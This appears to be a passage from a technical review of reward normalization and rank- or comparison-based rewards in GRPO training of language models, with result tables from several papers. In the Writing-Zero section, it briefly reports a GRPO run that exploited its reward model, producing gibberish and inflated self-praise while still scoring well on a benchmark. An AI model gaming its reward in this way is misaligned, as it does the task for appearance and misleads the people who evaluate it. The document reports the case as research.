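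Some evidence suggests that the difficulty of the training set matters. Niu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on an easy, a medium and a hard set of math problems. Accuracy improved only slightly with the easy set and more with the other two. However, the three sets come from different sources, so they differ in more than difficulty.

Deciding when to stop training also requires raw scores. Standardized advantages average zero in every group at every step, so they can't show whether the policy is still improving. Rising scores on the training problems aren't enough either. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, the two runs had similar training rewards but different accuracy on AIME 2025, whose problems were not in the training set. None of these experiments measures how much a stopping rule gains over a run of fixed length.

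### Replacing scores with ranks

Niu and colleagues object to absolute scores for two reasons. Correctness checks often give every answer in a group the same score, and the scores of learned reward models have no natural limits and can vary widely. Their framework, RLRR (Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards), ranks the answers in each group and computes the reward from the rank. For problems with a correctness check, the rank adds a bonus to the usual 1 or 0:

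reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(R/rank − 1)

R is the lowest rank, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The pure version drops the correctness score and spaces the ranks evenly between 0 and 1. With eight answers and no ties, the two versions give:

| Rank | Bonus added to correctness | Reward in the pure version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.57 |
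| 6 | 0.032 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Niu and colleagues say that the bonus favors the top answers, but it hardly separates the best from the second best. The largest gaps are in the middle of the ranking.

The pure version removes the unit before GRPO starts. Eight nearly identical answers receive the same eight rewards as eight answers that range from useless to excellent. Centring alone can't protect against near-ties here, because the sizes of the gaps have already been removed. The pure version also favors answers that win often over answers with a high average score, so it would now favor the bold style of answer from the earlier example in groups of any size.

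Even this version still uses absolute correctness when a check is available. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, then ranks shorter right answers first, in steps of 2,048 tokens. It uses a ranking model, which orders four answers at a time, only after applying those two criteria. After computing the advantages, RLRR also raises any right answer's advantage to at least −0.001 and lowers any wrong answer's to at most +0.001. The least bad answer in an all-wrong group therefore gets almost no reinforcement, much as under CoRPO's threshold.

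The table shows average accuracy on eight math tests and two logic tests.

| Policy and tests | GRPO | DAPO | Correctness plus rank | Pure version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, math | 53.4% | 54.0% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 1.5B, logic | 12.5% | 17.6% | 24.8% | 18.8% |
| 8B, math | 62.9% | 64.2% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| 8B, logic | 54.3% | 63.3% | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Some of these gains may come from the extra ranking model or from the preference for short answers. In an ablation on six math tests, sorting answers while ignoring correctness lowered the average from 47.1% to 45.7%, so the absolute check still helped.

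An experiment on writing gives a cleaner comparison, because the same reward model supplied both the scores and the ranks. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on WritingBench, a set of varied writing tasks. Converting the scores to ranks raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Training with their own ranking model gave 81.3, but that gain comes from using a different judge as well as from using ranks.

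### Comparing answers with one from the same group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) pick one answer from the group at random as the reference, and a judge compares the others with it. For 16 answers, this takes about 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair to get a complete ranking would take 120. The judge first writes principles that suit the task, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. The algorithm uses these values without further standardization.

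If the judge is consistent, this method approximates ranking with less computation but more noise. Averaged over all possible references, an answer's advantage depends only on how many of the others it beats, which is also what the evenly spaced ranks measure. A very good or very bad reference gives nearly every answer the same value, so the method drops groups in which about 13 or more of the 16 values agree. With a random reference and a consistent judge, it would drop roughly 40% of groups.

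Jia and colleagues considered using a good answer from an earlier step as the reference. This would have preserved some of the absolute scale, because a win would have meant reaching a known standard. They rejected the idea because the policy's answers would soon all beat the old one, and the comparison would then give no useful signal.

They trained Qwen3-32B-Base and scored its writing on 211 in-house requests, using a reward model that agreed closely with human ratings. The score rose from 1.23 before training to 3.84, compared with 2.83 for GRPO with a conventional reward model. The GRPO run had learned to exploit its reward model. Its texts turned into gibberish, and its passages of self-praise were seven times as long as those from the comparison-trained policy. It still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, higher than the comparison-trained policy's 8.29. This weakness of the benchmark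 is a reason to be careful with the 81.3 that Niu and colleagues report.

The gap was smaller when training started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. Human raters preferred the comparison-trained version in 28 of 166 cases and the GRPO version in 18, and they called the other 120 ties. That difference could easily be chance. The two methods also used different kinds of judges, so we can't tell from these results how much of the benefit comes from comparing answers.

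*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group at Alibaba, isolates the comparison better. The judge describes how two answers differ, writes weighted criteria for those differences, and rates the pair on each criterion from −2 to +2. The reward is the weighted average of these ratings. One of the two answers is the reference, again picked at random from the group. Checks with a definite result, such as a word limit, add a fixed amount to the reward for a pass and subtract it for a fail, so these parts of the reward keep their absolute meaning.

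The ratings from −2 to +2 show roughly how much better or worse an answer is than the reference, which a plain win or loss doesn't. But the judge writes new criteria for every pair, so two answers in the same group can both score +1 on different criteria. This means that even scores within a group don't share one scale.

For the training experiment, Jia and colleagues kept the policy and the data fixed and changed only the reward:

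| Reward | Average of five tests | Instructions (IFScale) | Judging (JudgeMark) | Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 68.4 | 54.8 | 43.8 | 82.2 |
| Rubric, each answer scored alone | 69.4 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
| Rubric, answers compared in pairs | 71.3 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The last two rows use the same general principles for writing rubrics, so the difference between them is the best evidence here for using comparisons instead of absolute rubric scores. The gain is 1.9 points, and more than half of it comes from JudgeMark. EQ-Bench scores fell slightly.

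### When one answer's reward depends on the others

Rankings and comparisons break an assumption behind GRPO. Subtracting the group's average is harmless when each answer's reward depends only on that answer. If the reward also depends on the rest of the group, changing one answer changes the others' rewards and therefore the average that training subtracts. Gao and colleagues prove that the average update then follows

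own reward + α × effect on the other answers' rewards, with α = −1/(G − 1)

where G is the group size. To raise the group's total reward, α would have to be +1. GRPO instead penalizes an answer for raising the rewards of the others, which Gao and colleagues compare to a tournament.

Suppose each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by a bonus for differing from the other answers in its group. Two equally good answers might earn 2.4 each if they differ and 0.8 each if they are identical. Either way the two rewards are equal, so both advantages are zero and the policy never learns to vary its answers. If the bonus is added instead of multiplied, larger groups preserve part of it, but only a third of its proper weight with four answers, three sevenths with eight, and always less than half.

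Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer as a random adult from a given country, and the reward was designed to make its answers match the real distribution of opinion. The squared error was 0.20 before training. It rose to 0.49 after GRPO with two answers per question, because the model had learned to give the majority's answer almost every time. With four or eight answers per question, it fell to 0.18. These runs used centring alone, and dividing by the standard deviation didn't help.

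Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. It lowered the error to about 0.08 at all three group sizes. For rewards built from pairwise distances, it needs no extra calls to a judge.

The damage depends on the reward. Li and colleagues used a reward that multiplied quality by difference, in groups of eight. Gao and colleagues calculate that GRPO can still reach 96% of the best possible value for that kind of reward at that group size. In training with a similar reward, however, the number of distinct answers among ten fell from 4.33 to 3.51 under GRPO and rose to 4.55 under Team-GRPO.

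When rewards are based purely on rank, eight answers always share the ranks from 1 to 8, so their average reward is 0.5 however good or bad they are. Competing for rank can still improve the policy, but the training reward can't show this improvement. A developer who wants to choose prompts by difficulty or notice a decline needs a separate absolute score. A judge's preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gao and colleagues show that the update then generally isn't the gradient of any objective, so training might keep moving from one answer to the next. Their experiments cover diversity and opinion matching, and the conclusions about rankings rest on the theory.

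### What published recipes do

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 don't agree on a treatment:

| Recipe | Main reward | Treatment of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Correctness and format | Group standardization |
| *Magistral* | Correctness | Scaling over a minibatch |
| Khatri and colleagues | Correctness | Batch scaling |
| Xu and colleagues | Medical rubrics and reward models | Frozen constants for each reward, then GRPO |
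| Weng and colleagues | Rubric, overall grade and code checks | Centring only |
| *Rufus-Air* (2026), search stage | Noisy scores with partial credit | Centring only |

One stage of *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe for training a language model after its initial training on text, teaches the model to answer questions by searching for information, with 16 attempts per question. Under group standardization, a single successful attempt would get +3.75 whether it beat the other 15 by 1.0 or by only 0.1. With centring alone, it gets +0.94 in the first case and +0.09 in the second. *Rufus-Air* dropped the division because the reward was noisy and a small gap might not mean much.

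They kept GRPO's division of each attempt's contribution by its length, which Dr. GRPO also removes. Attempts in this stage run from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, and without that division the longest ones would dominate the update. Over the run's 40 steps, the training reward and the pass rate on held-out questions rose together, but a single run can't show how much centring contributed.

Weng and colleagues object to the division for graded scores but consider it often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards.
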